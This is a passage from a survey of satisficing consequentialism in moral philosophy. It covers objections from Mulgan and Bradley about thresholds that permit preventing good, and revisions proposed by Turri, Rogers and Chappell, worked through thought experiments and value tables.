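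Someone could reply that other reasons, such as the agent's attachment to her own life, sometimes outweigh moral ones. Case accepts that this would make morality less demanding, but he points out that a maximizer can say the same. The reduced demands would come from denying that moral reasons always outweigh others, not from where the cut-off is set.

Chappell's appeal to blame offers another reply. A person who falls short of the best but stays above the line doesn't deserve resentment or guilt, which is surely a relief. Case considers two theories that agree exactly about what Sam has most reason to do and disagree only about whether blame would be apt if he failed to do it. If the theory on which blame is apt seems more demanding, Case suspects this is because being blamed is unpleasant, but that unpleasantness gives Sam a further reason to comply, so the two theories no longer agree about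 his reasons.

This last step is not convincing. Whether Sam *deserves* blame differs from whether anyone will blame him, and he can care about the first even if nobody ever finds out. A person who learns that she has done nothing shameful by keeping some of her salary has learned something important, even if her reasons for giving it away are as strong as before. The dead law also supports less than Case needs. It shows that a requirement without any force is not demanding, but not that whatever we have most reason to do is demanded of us.

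Still, Case has identified something satisficers need to justify. Moving the cut-off does not change the reasons to do better, and if those reasons are decisive, it is strange to be permitted to ignore them. Vallentyne suggests what satisficers would need to say by distinguishing insistent reasons, which bear on whether an act is permissible, from non-insistent reasons, which only make an act more desirable. For example, he has a reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because it would please her, but leaving the corners untidy would not seem wrong. Above some adequate level, the value of consequences might give only non-insistent reasons.

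Vallentyne also separates two complaints about maximizing that Case treats together: that it requires too much sacrifice, and that it leaves people too little moral freedom, since only one act is permissible unless several tie for best. A theory can be open to one complaint without the other. Ethical egoism, which requires each person to do whatever is best for herself, doesn't require excessive sacrifice but leaves her almost no choice. A theory that permitted only the 30% of options that were worst for the agent would leave her plenty of choice but require far too much sacrifice. A permitted band below the best always adds to an agent's freedom in this sense, but how much sacrifice it spares her depends on which options fall inside it.

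## Does satisficing permit preventing good for no reason?

A permitted band wide enough to spare people much sacrifice may also include acts that nobody would want to permit. Tim Mulgan raised this objection to Slote in a 1993 article. In *The Demands of Consequentialism*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the article, Mulgan (1994) argues that any threshold low enough to make morality less demanding, as Slote wants, is also low enough to permit plainly wrong acts. In 2001 Mulgan extended the argument to killing. In 2006 Bradley argued that satisficing consequentialism allows an agent to prevent something good when she has no reason to.

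### Enough for each person, or enough in total?

In Mulgan's main example, Achilles is locked in a room with a computer whose screen shows how many people live below the poverty line. If he types a number, that many people will rise out of poverty and the door will open. Every number takes the same trivial effort and requires no sacrifice from him. He types a large number that is well below the one on the screen. When asked why, he says that he is a satisficing consequentialist and that rescuing so many people in one day is good enough. Mulgan calls this justification absurd, and it seems hard to defend.

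Mulgan thinks this story is nearly the same as Slote's fairy tale, which is also fantastic. In the version Mulgan discusses, a dead warrior named Eric arrives in Valhalla and asks the gods to make his family and their descendants fairly well off. Slote defends Eric's choice to ask for less than the best for his family. But Eric also asks for nothing for anyone else, although he could have used his wish to help all the poor.

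Slote's principle is that people may do less for others than they can, as long as they do enough good. "Enough" could mean enough good for each person they could help, or enough good in total.

If satisficing requires that each person get enough, Achilles acts wrongly, because he leaves many people with nothing. But anyone who stops giving while she could still help somebody who is badly off also acts wrongly. There will always be such a person, so Mulgan concludes that this version of satisficing is as demanding in practice as maximizing.

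If only the total matters, the threshold has to be one that people can reach without an unreasonable sacrifice. Suppose an ordinary person could lift 50 people out of poverty over her lifetime before the sacrifice became unreasonable. A fixed threshold could then be no higher than 50 rescues. If the screen shows 700 million people in poverty, Achilles may type 50 and leave the other 699,999,950 poor. Under a percentage threshold he must rescue more, but at 90% he may still leave 70 million people in poverty when he could rescue them without any sacrifice.

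Slote's two reasons for moderation, that one does not need more and that one is already satisfied, do not excuse Achilles for stopping. He doesn't need anyone else to be rescued, but the people on the other side of the door do. He would have a good excuse if nobody needed anything more, but a morality that let people stop only then would be extremely demanding. Mulgan says that if Achilles is satisfied with the world he leaves behind, this merely reflects badly on him. An ideal moral observer would not be satisfied with it, because Achilles could have ended poverty without giving anything up.

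Mulgan thinks Slote's idea sounds plausible because, in everyday moral talk, "good enough" usually describes someone's effort. He imagines two doctors in an overstretched emergency ward. Steady tires easily and stops when he is exhausted, with many patients still waiting. Speedy treats twice as many patients and stops while she is still fresh, leaving a few who need urgent treatment. Most people would excuse Steady and blame Speedy. Yet Speedy has treated more patients, probably done a larger share of what she could have done, and left the ward in a better state. If we judge only by results, we cannot excuse Steady without also excusing Speedy.

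Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, explains more generally that a threshold of value goes wrong because better outcomes are not always harder to bring about. A low threshold lets people refuse an easy act that would do enormous good, while a high one can require a severe sacrifice for a result barely better than that of a much easier act. Weber concludes that, as a response to the demandingness objection, this kind of satisficing is "without theoretical promise".

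Slote could avoid part of this problem because his case rests more on moderation than on relief from sacrifice. He could set the threshold at 99% of the most good an agent could do and accept that morality remains demanding, but this would still permit Achilles to leave seven million people in poverty.

### The bystander on the bridge

Mulgan's 2001 case is more disturbing. Turri describes it in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*. A trolley carrying ten people is hurtling towards a cliff. Mary is on a bridge above the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander named Bob. She knows the outcome of each option, and none would require any sacrifice from her.

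| Mary's option | Result | Survivors, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops | 11 |
| Shoot Bob | His body covers the tracks and stops the trolley | 10 |
| Throw the light sandbag | The trolley teeters on the edge and two passengers fall to their deaths | 9 |
| Throw Bob | The trolley kills him, and one passenger falls to his death | 9 |
| Do nothing | All ten passengers die | 1 |

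In Turri's reconstruction, Mulgan first assumes that a satisficer would let Mary throw the light sandbag, since this saves most of the passengers. If that outcome is good enough, so is any outcome at least as good. Shooting Bob has a better outcome than throwing the light sandbag, so the satisficer must also let Mary shoot him. But she obviously may not shoot him, especially when she could save everyone by throwing the heavy sandbag.

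In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater supposes that the satisficer requires Mary to do at least 90% of the good she could. Compared with doing nothing, the heavy sandbag saves ten lives and the light one saves eight. Shooting Bob saves ten and takes one, for a net gain of nine. A 90% threshold therefore permits Mary to shoot Bob but forbids her to throw the light sandbag.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because for any threshold below 100%, satisficing still permits shooting Bob if the trolley carries enough passengers. With N passengers, shooting Bob achieves (N − 1)/N of the most good Mary can achieve, which is 95% for 20 passengers and 99% for 100.

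Maximizing act-consequentialism also has trouble with killing. Critics have long complained that it would allow a surgeon to kill one person secretly and use the organs to save five. But as Slater points out, a maximizer can at least answer that the killing leads to the best result, and that people recoil from it because killings usually turn out badly. The satisficer cannot say this about Bob, because throwing the heavy sandbag is better by her own ranking.

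Turri adds a condition about personal sacrifice to reject the assumption that throwing the light sandbag is good enough. A satisficer might instead add a rule against killing, but that rule would come from outside a theory meant to judge acts by their outcomes. It also wouldn't prohibit what Achilles does, since he kills nobody.

### Getting up from the couch

In Bradley's case, the outcome will be worth 100 if an agent stays on her couch, but only 20 if she gets up and prevents the better outcome. The case requires neither a killing nor a magic computer.

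Suppose, for example, that a stream starts on a woman's land and is about to bring water to 100 households in a dry valley. She has no use for the water. If she gets up and closes her gate, only 20 of those households will get any. Each household that gets water adds 1 to the value of the outcome.

Suppose an outcome is good enough if it is worth at least 20. Both staying on the couch (worth 100) and closing the gate (worth 20) are then right. She may therefore get up and close the gate, depriving 80 households of water, even though this benefits nobody, herself included. Bradley concludes that a theory with this implication is false.

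The same problem can arise at any fixed threshold, since there can be an outcome that just reaches it and a better one that the agent could prevent. If the threshold were 50 instead of 20, she could close the gate until it supplied only 50 households. Bringing about the worse outcome when there is no reason to do so is gratuitous prevention of goodness.

The people in Slote's examples let a better outcome pass rather than prevent it. Suppose instead that the family at the motel already has the key to the nicer room and is about to go in. The owner runs after them, takes back the key and sends them to the plainer room, though no one else wants the nicer one. The family ends up in the same room as in Slote's story, so if it was good enough there, it is good enough here, and satisficing counts her act as right. Yet most people would think she had behaved badly.

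The examples about one's own good are more convincing. If a colleague puts a free snack on your desk and you push it away, you prevent a small benefit but do nothing wrong. Nor does the hero do anything wrong if he tells the gods to stop while they are counting out an enormous fortune for him. People have wide freedom to turn away benefits meant for themselves, but the woman with the gate is turning away a benefit meant for other people.

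### Does the case carry over to comparative tests?

Bradley claims that comparative forms of satisficing consequentialism face the same objection, but the fraction test gives the right answer when there are only the two original options. The best outcome is worth 100 and the worst 20, so the gap between them is 80. If an act may fall short of the best by up to a third of that gap, its outcome must be worth at least 73⅓, so closing the gate is wrong. It is wrong for any fraction below one, because the worse of two options always falls short by the whole gap.

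The objection works only if the woman has a third option that is even worse than closing the gate, which loosens the test as it did for the health official. If she could also poison the stream, with an outcome worth −200, any outcome worth at least 0 would be good enough, so closing the gate, at 20, would be permissible. It would be permissible as long as the third option was worth −140 or less.

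More generally, if the permitted fraction is f, closing the gate becomes permissible once the worst option is worth no more than 100 − 80/f. For a stricter fraction of one tenth, that is −700. If a satisficer chooses a smaller fraction, the third option must be worse to make closing the gate permissible, but she cannot rule out such an option. So Bradley's claim is correct, though his two-option case does not establish it for the fraction test.

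If satisficing permits any outcome within a fixed distance of the best, it can permit preventing good even without a third option, provided the loss is small enough. If an outcome may fall short of the best by 30 households, the woman is not permitted to close the gate fully, but she may close it partway and leave 70 households with water.

Hurka's wording does better. It requires the agent to achieve a reasonable percentage of the largest *improvement* she can make. Suppose the percentage is two thirds. If improvement is measured against how things now stand, with the valley still dry, supplying 70 households is enough, so she may again close the gate partway. But if it is measured against what would happen if she did nothing, she may not close the gate at all, because doing so makes things worse.

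This last version gives the right answer in Bradley's case, but only because it gives doing nothing a special role. It can also permit another kind of gratuitous prevention. Suppose the woman could open a second spring, giving water to 200 households instead of 100. She could open it and then cut off 30 households for no reason. She would still have supplied 70 more households than if she had stayed on the couch, which is more than two thirds of the improvement she could have made.

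### Doing and allowing

A satisficer could respond that preventing a good outcome is worse than failing to produce one. Many moral theories distinguish in this way between doing harm and allowing it. With this distinction, the satisficer could say that the motel owner may leave the better room empty but may not take back the key.

But consequentialists usually reject the distinction. If only the consequences matter, it makes no difference whether a household lacks water because someone closed a gate or because nobody opened one. Singer's drowning child example relies on the same idea, since the person who walks past the pond merely allows the child to drown. A satisficer who reintroduces the distinction to handle the couch case no longer judges acts only by whether their outcomes are good enough.

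It is not easy either to state a version of the distinction between doing and allowing that helps. Suppose an agent gets credit for a good outcome only if she does something to bring it about, and not if she merely allows it. If the woman stays on her couch, all 100 households get water, but she gets no credit because she did nothing, so she falls below the threshold of 20. If she gets up and closes the gate, she brings about an outcome worth 20 and reaches the threshold. The principle therefore implies that staying on the couch is wrong and closing the gate is right, which is backwards.

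A satisficer could try a more careful rule, for example that people may settle for good enough when adding good but must never reduce the good that would have happened anyway. This gives the right verdict about the gate, but it constrains how people may treat others regardless of whether the outcome is good enough. It also fails to condemn Achilles, who does wrong even though he adds an enormous amount of good and prevents none.

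Weber states the principle that an act is wrong if the agent could have brought about a better outcome at no greater burden to herself. This covers both cases, since Achilles could have typed the full number just as easily, and the woman would have spared herself a walk by staying on the couch. Weber thinks the principle is plausible only if we interpret "no greater burden" narrowly, but neither case requires a fine comparison of burdens.

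### Tucker's defence

Tucker argues that the three most prominent objections to satisficing all fail, and he concludes that the debate is in a kind of stalemate. This conclusion would be surprising if Bradley's case were decisive.

One of the three is Pettit's complaint that turning down something better needs a countervailing reason. Tucker answers it, as in the case of the hero's wish, by appealing to reasons that justify a choice without requiring it. A satisficer needs the claim he calls Asymmetry, that the advantages of a better option require people to choose it only if the alternative is not good enough. Otherwise, those advantages merely justify choosing it.

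Another objection is that satisficing is incoherent, because someone who wants as much of a good as possible frustrates her own aim by accepting less. Tucker replies that a satisficer has a different aim, such as a life with at least 9 million units of well-being. If she can have 9,000,000 or 9,000,001 units, both options give her what she wants. He adds that incoherence seems a greater danger for the motivated submaximizer, who does want as much as she can get.

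The remaining objection, from Bradley, is that a satisficer's choice is "completely gratuitous", since she has no reason not to do what is best. Tucker replies that she does have a reason. Nine million units of well-being strongly justify choosing a life that contains them, and whatever justifies choosing that life also justifies not choosing the alternatives, including the life with one more unit.

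He supports this with a simple form of utilitarianism in which only total well-being matters. Suppose you can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack. The 50 units justify choosing Joe over Jack, but they equally justify choosing Jack over Joe. So a single reason can justify both choosing an option and rejecting it.

This may be right as an account of how reasons can work, but it does not explain why the woman may close the gate. The outcome worth 20 is good because 20 households have water. Those households would also have had water if she had left the gate open, so their benefit is no reason to close it. Tucker more or less concedes this when he says that the satisficer's reason does not count *against* the best option, because the best option contains the same 9 million units and one more. The Joe and Jack case is different, since neither choice gives up any of the total good.

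Tucker can answer that the woman doesn't need a reason to prefer the worse outcome, because under Asymmetry that outcome only has to be good enough. But Bradley's case tests whether this is true when other people's good is at stake. Tucker replies to Bradley's general complaint and never discusses the couch case. He shows that someone could accept the permission without contradicting herself, but a counterexample is meant to show that the permission is false.

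A defender could use Tucker's view to reach a better verdict. For the purposes of his paper, Tucker counts an option as good enough if the agent flourishes in it. This standard fits the case of the office worker and her snack. If it were extended to other people, an outcome might be good enough only if everyone affected flourishes. The 80 households without water do not flourish, so the woman would have to leave the gate open unless something outweighed their need.

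In *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing*, Tucker (2021) develops a view of this kind about what God has reason to do for creatures. A life is fully good when it has all the goodness it ought to have. A human life with one unit of pleasure and no pain is not fully good, because human beings ought to have more pleasure. Einstein could have been a little smarter, but he was not deprived of intelligence. According to Tucker, a creature's well-being requires God to make its life fully good unless something outweighs it. Beyond that point, the creature's well-being justifies making its life better but does not require it. Since a life with suffering is not fully good, God always needs a countervailing reason to allow suffering.

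This gives the satisficer a threshold that is not just a number, and it protects the thirsty households. But Tucker restricts the argument to reasons that come from a single creature's well-being, excluding others, such as promises and fairness. He also suggests that satisficing may fit divine ethics better than human ethics. If human beings had the same reasons to help everyone whose life falls short, they would face the heavy demands that Mulgan found when each person must get enough. To make those demands bearable, something else, such as the burden on the agent, would have to outweigh the reasons to help, and that, rather than the threshold, would limit what people must do.

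The view also still permits some gratuitous prevention. Suppose all 100 households already flourish, and the stream would only fill their garden ponds, which they would enjoy. The woman gets up and closes the gate for no reason. Under Asymmetry, the neighbours' extra pleasure justifies leaving the gate open but does not require it, so she may close it as far as their well-being is concerned. Hurka is probably right that nobody has a duty to make happy people happier, but it does not follow that anyone may stop them from becoming happier.

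A satisficer might reply that people are reacting to the woman's character. Anyone who walks to a gate just to keep water from her neighbours seems spiteful, but a spiteful person can still act permissibly. This reply is somewhat convincing in the case of the ponds, where the loss is small, but barely convincing where 80 households go without water. Tucker may well be right that there is a stalemate over choices about one's own good, but Bradley has the stronger argument about choices that concern other people's good.

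## Does it help to require a personal sacrifice?

Closing the gate brings no benefit to the woman or to anyone else. An obvious repair is to permit less than the best only when the best would require a sacrifice from the agent. This would also make satisficing a closer response to the demandingness objection, which is about how much an agent must sacrifice to act morally.

### Turri's condition

In reply to Mulgan's case of Mary on the bridge, Turri proposes that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have brought about a better one without sacrificing anything of appreciable personal importance. Mary can save everyone by throwing the heavy sandbag, and she sacrifices nothing by doing so. No other outcome is therefore good enough, so she may not throw the light sandbag or shoot Bob. Under the same condition, Achilles may not type a smaller number and the woman may not close her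 gate. Turri sees no interesting sense in which requiring a better outcome is too demanding when the agent sacrifices nothing for it.

Turri then imagines that Mulgan might change the case by giving Mary an old spinal injury, so that throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. Turri replies that his condition is only necessary, so it does not imply that she may throw the light sandbag instead. He adds that it is no longer clear she must throw the heavy one.

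But the condition has a worse result here than Turri mentions. Throwing the heavy sandbag would now paralyze Mary, so the best outcome she can bring about without personal sacrifice is the one in which she shoots Bob and ten people survive. Throwing the light sandbag leaves only nine survivors, which is not good enough, so it is wrong. Mary must therefore accept paralysis unless she may shoot Bob. A satisficer could avoid this by leaving killings out of the comparison, but would then need a rule against killing as well as a rule about sacrifice.

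Turri admits that satisficers still need a sufficient condition, one that tells an agent when an outcome *is* good enough.

### Bradley's complete principle

Bradley builds a complete principle from Turri's idea. Under this principle, an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative that is good enough for the agent. She may always protect a decent life for herself, but she must do at least as much good as she could while protecting it.

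A story makes Bradley's purely numerical counterexample easier to follow. A woman has a vial of medicine that she needs. She could keep it, give it to a stranger with the same illness, or send it to a laboratory that would copy it and cure 20 strangers. She has no special reason to prefer the one stranger to the 20.

| Option | Value for the agent | Value for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the vial to the laboratory | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
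| Give it to one stranger | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep it | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose that 50 is good enough for the agent and 0 is not. Then keeping the vial is the only option that is good enough for her. The principle compares every act with that option alone, so an act is right if its total is at least 50. Giving the vial to one stranger is right because its total is 50. The laboratory's 1,000 does not raise the threshold, because that option would leave her with 0.

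But she also ends up with 0 if she gives the vial to the stranger. Choosing the stranger over the laboratory deprives other people of 950 units and gains her nothing. If she couldn't keep the vial, sending it to the laboratory would involve no sacrifice compared with giving it to the stranger, so Turri's condition would rule out giving it to the stranger. The condition doesn't rule that out when she could have kept the vial, even though she doesn't keep it.

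This is again gratuitous prevention of goodness. The principle allows it because it requires only that the best option involve a sacrifice for the agent, not that the agent avoid that sacrifice by doing something else.

### The charity envelope

The natural correction is to compare how the agent would fare under each better alternative with how she fares under the act she chooses. Bradley considers a version of this that, according to Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing*, he credits to a conversation with the philosopher Garrett Cullity. On this version, an act is right if it has the best outcome, or if its outcome reaches a set level and every better alternative would be worse for the agent.

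This gives the right answers about the vial. Giving it to the stranger is wrong, because the laboratory option is better and no worse for the woman. Keeping it is permissible if the set level is no higher than 50, because the only better option would leave her with nothing.

Bradley objects with another case, in which Jack finds an envelope of money intended for charity. He can leave it alone, keep it, or give it to Will.

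| Jack's option | Value for Jack | Value for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the money | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Keep it | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Pass it to Will | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the set level is 20 or lower, Jack may keep the money, because both better options are worse for him. He may not pass it to Will, because leaving it alone would do more good and be no worse for him. So the principle permits the option that does the least good. Raising the level to 30 would forbid keeping the money here. But if the envelope held enough to double every value, keeping it would be worth 40 and permissible again.

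Bradley accepts that keeping the money isn't gratuitous, since Jack gains from it, but he objects that the gain isn't enough to justify keeping it. Rogers's *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (2010) calls this an inappropriate prevention of goodness and takes Bradley's challenge to cover both gratuitous and inappropriate preventions.

### Theft or lost value?

Taking money intended for charity is stealing, and that may be why Jack's act seems so plainly wrong. We can test this by keeping the numbers the same and changing who owns the money.

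Chappell describes someone who, while sleepwalking, schedules a large transfer from his own savings to an effective charity. He wakes up in time to cancel it. Suppose cancelling would be worth 20 to him and would deprive other people of 100. The Cullity version permits him to cancel, just as it permits keeping the envelope. This permission is much easier to accept because the savings are his, even though he may be ungenerous.

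The money could also belong to nobody. *Accommodating Options*, a paper on how a moral theory should make room for permissions to do less than the best, considers indivisible goods that nobody has a claim to, like manna from heaven. It holds that when everyone starts out equally well off, it is morally best for such a good to go to whoever would benefit most. So it would be morally worse for Jack to take unclaimed money that others would benefit from more, but few people would judge him as harshly as they would a thief.

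The values are the same in all three versions, so our different reactions must come from ownership. Theft can also seem wrong when it destroys almost no value. If Jack takes money worth 21 to its owner and 20 to him, only one unit is lost, but most people would still say he should have left it alone. But property rights are not absolute. Weber gives the example of someone lost in the mountains who can alert the rescue service only by burning another person's belongings, and thinks requiring him to respect the owner's rights would be too demanding.

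Much of the force of Bradley's case therefore comes from the theft. A satisficer could reasonably reply that theft is a separate matter, although a consequentialist has difficulty saying why it is separate. But an objection based on value alone remains. Suppose the money is Jack's own, and that by giving it away he would lose 1 unit and others would gain 10,000. Every better alternative is still worse for Jack, so he may refuse, provided the outcome reaches the set level. Similarly, a man could leave a child to drown to keep his shoes dry. The Cullity version requires only that the agent would lose something, however small the loss is compared with what other people would gain.

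### Rogers's version

Rogers adds several conditions to deal with these cases. On his version, an act is right if it has the best outcome. Otherwise it must satisfy all of the following:

- The situation after the act is worth at least a set number, n.
- The situation after the act is at least as good as the situation before it.
- For every better alternative, either that alternative would leave the agent significantly worse off than she was before, or its outcome would not be appreciably better than the outcome of the act.

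The requirement not to make things worse excludes many harmful acts, but Rogers uses an example to show that it isn't sufficient. Smith eats a cookie and enjoys it. If he had left it alone, he would have had the same pleasure and other people would have had some too. Eating the cookie makes things better than they were, but prevents a better outcome for no reason. The condition about better alternatives rules out eating it, because Smith would have lost nothing by leaving it alone.

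Whether a sacrifice is significant depends on how much good it would do. A bruised arm might excuse someone from doing a trivial favour but not from saving a life. Rogers says these judgments are largely intuitive and that he has no precise method for making them.

Whether a result is "appreciably better" similarly depends on how much trouble the act would take. Trent is relaxing on a bench and could get up, walk to a snack stand and buy a candy bar, which he would enjoy only a little. Rogers thinks the result would not be appreciably better, so Trent may stay where he is. According to Rogers, someone who thinks it *would* be appreciably better should also be willing to say that Trent ought to get up.

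The principle also gives the right answer about the envelope. Jack does not have the money yet, so leaving it alone would not make him worse off than he was, and he is not permitted to keep it. The sleepwalker already has his savings, so he is permitted to cancel the transfer if the loss is significant compared with the good the money would do. The principle distinguishes the two cases much as ordinary morality does, but without relying on the idea of property.

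A requirement of personal sacrifice that measures loss from what the agent has at the time protects those holdings whether or not he has a right to them. It protects rightful ownership only because people usually own what they already have. Suppose Jack took an envelope of money that wasn't his last week and has been enjoying the money since. Taking it was wrong, but returning it now would leave him worse off than he is. If losing 20 units is a significant sacrifice when others stand to gain 100, he may keep the money.

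### Does Rogers meet Bradley's conditions?

Bradley ends his paper with two conditions that satisficers must meet for their view to be worth considering, and Rogers claims to meet both. Satisficers must show that satisficing is necessary to solve some problem, such as demandingness, and they must produce a version that does not permit the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

This version handles the familiar cases of gratuitous prevention well. The woman may not close her gate, since she could leave it open without sacrifice. Mary may not shoot Bob when she can throw the heavy sandbag without sacrifice.

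But the exact wording leaves a gap. Suppose a man is about to give away all his savings, which are worth 50 to him and 60 to the recipients. If he ticks a box on the form, a sponsor who would not miss the money will double the gift, making it worth 120. He leaves the box empty for no reason. The situation is still better than before, since 60 is more than 50, and n could easily be 50 or lower. The only better option, ticking the box, would leave him 50 units worse off than before. If losing all one's savings is a significant sacrifice compared with a gift worth 120, Rogers's principle permits him to leave the box empty.

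This is the same mistake as in the case of the vial. The man loses his savings either way, so the loss can't justify his failure to tick the box. Rogers could fix this by requiring that a better alternative also leave the agent worse off than the act she chooses, which is the comparison in the Cullity version.

A defender might instead accept the permission. *Accommodating Options* distinguishes two ways of measuring the sacrifice an act requires. In its example of a burning building, you could save five people and suffer moderate burns, or save those five and five more and suffer the same burns plus some light bruising. Suppose you are not required to suffer moderate burns to save five people. If we compare each act only with doing nothing, saving five remains optional, even though you could have saved ten. If we compare the acts with each other, saving only five looks wrong, because saving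 the other five would have added only light bruising. The paper cites the philosopher Theron Pummer as thinking that conventional wisdom probably favours the comparison with doing nothing, and tentatively agrees that it does.

On that view, someone who gives away everything he has does nothing wrong by giving it inefficiently. This is hard to believe when the better gift requires no extra sacrifice. Rogers also cannot use this view as a defence, because Bradley's condition prohibits leaving the box empty for no reason.

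In other cases Rogers's version forbids too much. Suppose you can take a holiday by yourself in Fiji or Belgium. You would enjoy Fiji appreciably more, but Belgium would still be better than staying at home. Going to Fiji would involve no sacrifice, so Rogers's principle makes it morally wrong to go to Belgium. *Accommodating Options* objects that a foolish choice which affects only yourself is not usually morally wrong. The principle also forbids giving up Fiji so that a friend can go to Belgium, if you would have enjoyed your trip appreciably more than he will enjoy his. It even forbids injuring yourself through carelessness at the gym, since that makes the situation worse than it was.

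Slote's fairy-tale hero also acts wrongly on this view, since asking for a larger fortune would have involved no sacrifice. Rogers presents his view as capturing the central ideas of recent satisficers, yet the hero is the example that first made satisficing attractive. The view permits moderation only where the extra good is slight, as with Trent's candy bar.

### What is left for the threshold to do?

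For Bradley's other condition, Rogers says that his version solves two problems that maximizing does not, because it limits how much an agent must sacrifice and leaves room for supererogatory acts. Both claims are largely correct, but Bradley asks whether satisficing is *necessary* to solve such problems. Turri's *Satisficing* mentions other ways to make consequentialism less demanding, such as making the goodness of outcomes relative to the agent or giving more weight to bad consequences for her. Either could excuse her from a large sacrifice without setting a level at which an outcome is good enough.

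The level n seems unnecessary even in Rogers's own principle. Suppose we delete it and keep everything else. The woman with $1,000 a month to spare could still refuse a significant sacrifice, and giving more would still be supererogatory. She would not be allowed to close a gate on her neighbours for no reason, and Mary would still have to throw the heavy sandbag. All of these verdicts come from the conditions about sacrifice and about making things worse.

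The number n matters only when an outcome falls below it, and there it removes the permission. If no available outcome reaches n, the agent must do whatever is best. *Accommodating Options* points out that she would then have to give up her own life to save one other person who would be a single unit better off. A low enough n would rarely have this effect or any other. If n is high, the agent faces the full demands of maximizing whenever things are bad, such as in a famine, and the demandingness objection began with famine relief. *Accommodating Options* adds that the principle does not explain where n comes from or why it should have one value rather than another.

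Mulgan raised a different doubt in his published reply to Turri. He argued that views of this kind are not really consequentialist, because they define obligations partly by what the agent loses by acting and not just by features of outcomes. Rogers answers that the agent's loss *is* a feature of the outcome, and he is right that a consequentialist can count it. But a judgment of impartial value already counts that loss along with everyone else's. The sacrifice rule gives it a further role because it falls on the person who is acting. Jack's loss of 20 units can excuse him from giving the money away, while the same loss to a stranger would only reduce the total.

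Tucker calls an agent who follows such a rule a motivated submaximizer, not a satisficer. Chappell acknowledges that what remains is maximizing within constraints. No set level of value makes an outcome good enough. The agent must do the best she can within a limit on the burdens morality may impose, or at whatever greater burden she is willing to accept. "Enough" then describes how much of a burden she has to take on, and satisficers still have to say how much that is. Turri leaves "appreciable personal importance" undefined, and Rogers relies on intuition to decide which sacrifices are significant.

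## Can effort or efficiency fix the threshold?

The burden a person must accept can be measured in willpower. Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* (online 2017, print 2019) requires people to do as much good as they can without exerting more willpower than morality can reasonably require.

### A ceiling on effort

Chappell first tried out the idea in a blog post, *Satisficing by Effort* (2011). In that version, an act is permissible if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative the agent could perform with up to X units of effort. Because X is only an upper limit, an agent who can do more good with less effort must do so.

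Slater uses an example from the philosopher Joe Horton to show what is wrong with this rule. A building is collapsing on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the rubble crush your arms, or save both children with exactly the same injury to yourself. Suppose morality cannot demand that you give up your arms, so the ceiling is below the effort this would take. The rule then compares each act only with doing nothing, so it permits you to save one child and leave the other. This is the same mistake as in the vial of medicine case.

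The published version corrects it. Let v be the value of an act's outcome and w the willpower the act takes. An act A is permissible if and only if v(A) ≥ v(B) for every alternative B with w(B) ≤ max(X, w(A)). In other words, an act is wrong exactly when the agent could have produced a better outcome with X units of willpower or with as much as the act takes, whichever is greater. Saving one child is now wrong, because saving both takes no more willpower.

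Suppose the ceiling is 10 and a volunteer has four options:

| Option | Willpower | Good done | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | No |
| Help for an hour | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Help all day, carelessly | 20 | 70 | No |
| Help all day, carefully | 20 | 90 | Yes |

The permitted band has a gap. Helping for an hour is permitted, but helping carelessly all day is wrong, even though it does more good, because the volunteer could have done still more good with the same willpower.

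### Why willpower?

Chappell argues against a limit on lost welfare, which might seem the more obvious choice, by comparing two men who would each lose the same share of their savings by giving to charity. One scheduled the transfer while sleepwalking and only has to leave it alone, and his dream has already made him more used to the idea. The other has never thought of giving away so much and would have to act against his habits and his idea of himself. Chappell thinks morality is less demanding for the sleepwalker. This also explains why requiring people to act usually seems more demanding than requiring them to refrain, without treating the distinction between doing and allowing as morally basic.

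Exercise is another example. A lazy person may know that going to the gym would make her feel better, even while she is there, and still find it very hard to go. The demand to go is burdensome even though meeting it would leave her no worse off overall. The relevant effort is getting herself to the gym, not lifting the weights.

Chappell also borrows an argument from David Sobel. The rich lose welfare if they are required to give up their money, but the poor lose far more if the rich are allowed to keep it. If lost welfare made a moral theory demanding, we should complain that ordinary morality demands too much of the poor. Nobody does, and Chappell thinks this is because ordinary morality allows the poor to suffer hardship but does not require them to do anything especially hard.

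These arguments show that effort is a burden, but they leave open whether lost welfare is one too. In Chappell's example, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his feelings, and he can save either five strangers or his best friend. Letting his friend die would be easy now, but once the pill wears off he would be devastated for the rest of his life. Chappell accepts that Adam must save the five. Many people will think that a lifetime of grief is a serious burden, however little willpower it takes to choose it. For readers who agree, Chappell suggests a hybrid view that counts both effort and welfare, but he prefers to avoid it, partly because it would need a way to balance the two.

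A reader of *Satisficing by Effort* raised the opposite problem. Suppose the effort ceiling is 100. One option takes 100 units of effort and produces 50 units of good for the agent and 1,000 for others. Another takes 101 units and produces 51 and 1,001. The agent may choose the first, even though the second is better for everyone, including her. The clause Chappell later added makes no difference, because the better option takes slightly more effort.

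### How blame sets the ceiling

Norcross could object that X is one more arbitrary number. Chappell again answers by starting from blame and from the concern for others that a person's conduct shows. He suggests that, for a consequentialist, concern consists of how much someone values other people's welfare and how much effort she will make to promote it. X is the amount of willpower that a particular person must be willing to exert at a particular time to count as adequately concerned.

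Suppose a selfish man needs 40 units of willpower to treat his colleagues decently. Years later he has become kinder, and the same behaviour takes him 10. His ceiling falls from 40 to 10, though he may have been obliged to behave in much the same way all along. He could not have excused his earlier conduct by saying that decency was hard for him, because his own lack of concern made it hard.

The same reasoning applies to spite. Imagine that the woman on the couch longs to deprive her neighbours of water and has to struggle not to close the gate. Wanting to harm people for its own sake is incompatible with adequate concern, so her ceiling rises at least as high as the effort of restraining herself. She must therefore leave the gate open. Chappell allows an exception. Suppose a man is resisting the temptation to pop a child's soap bubble when someone asks him for a last-minute donation to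 an extremely effective project. If he has the willpower for only one of these, he may pop the bubble and donate.

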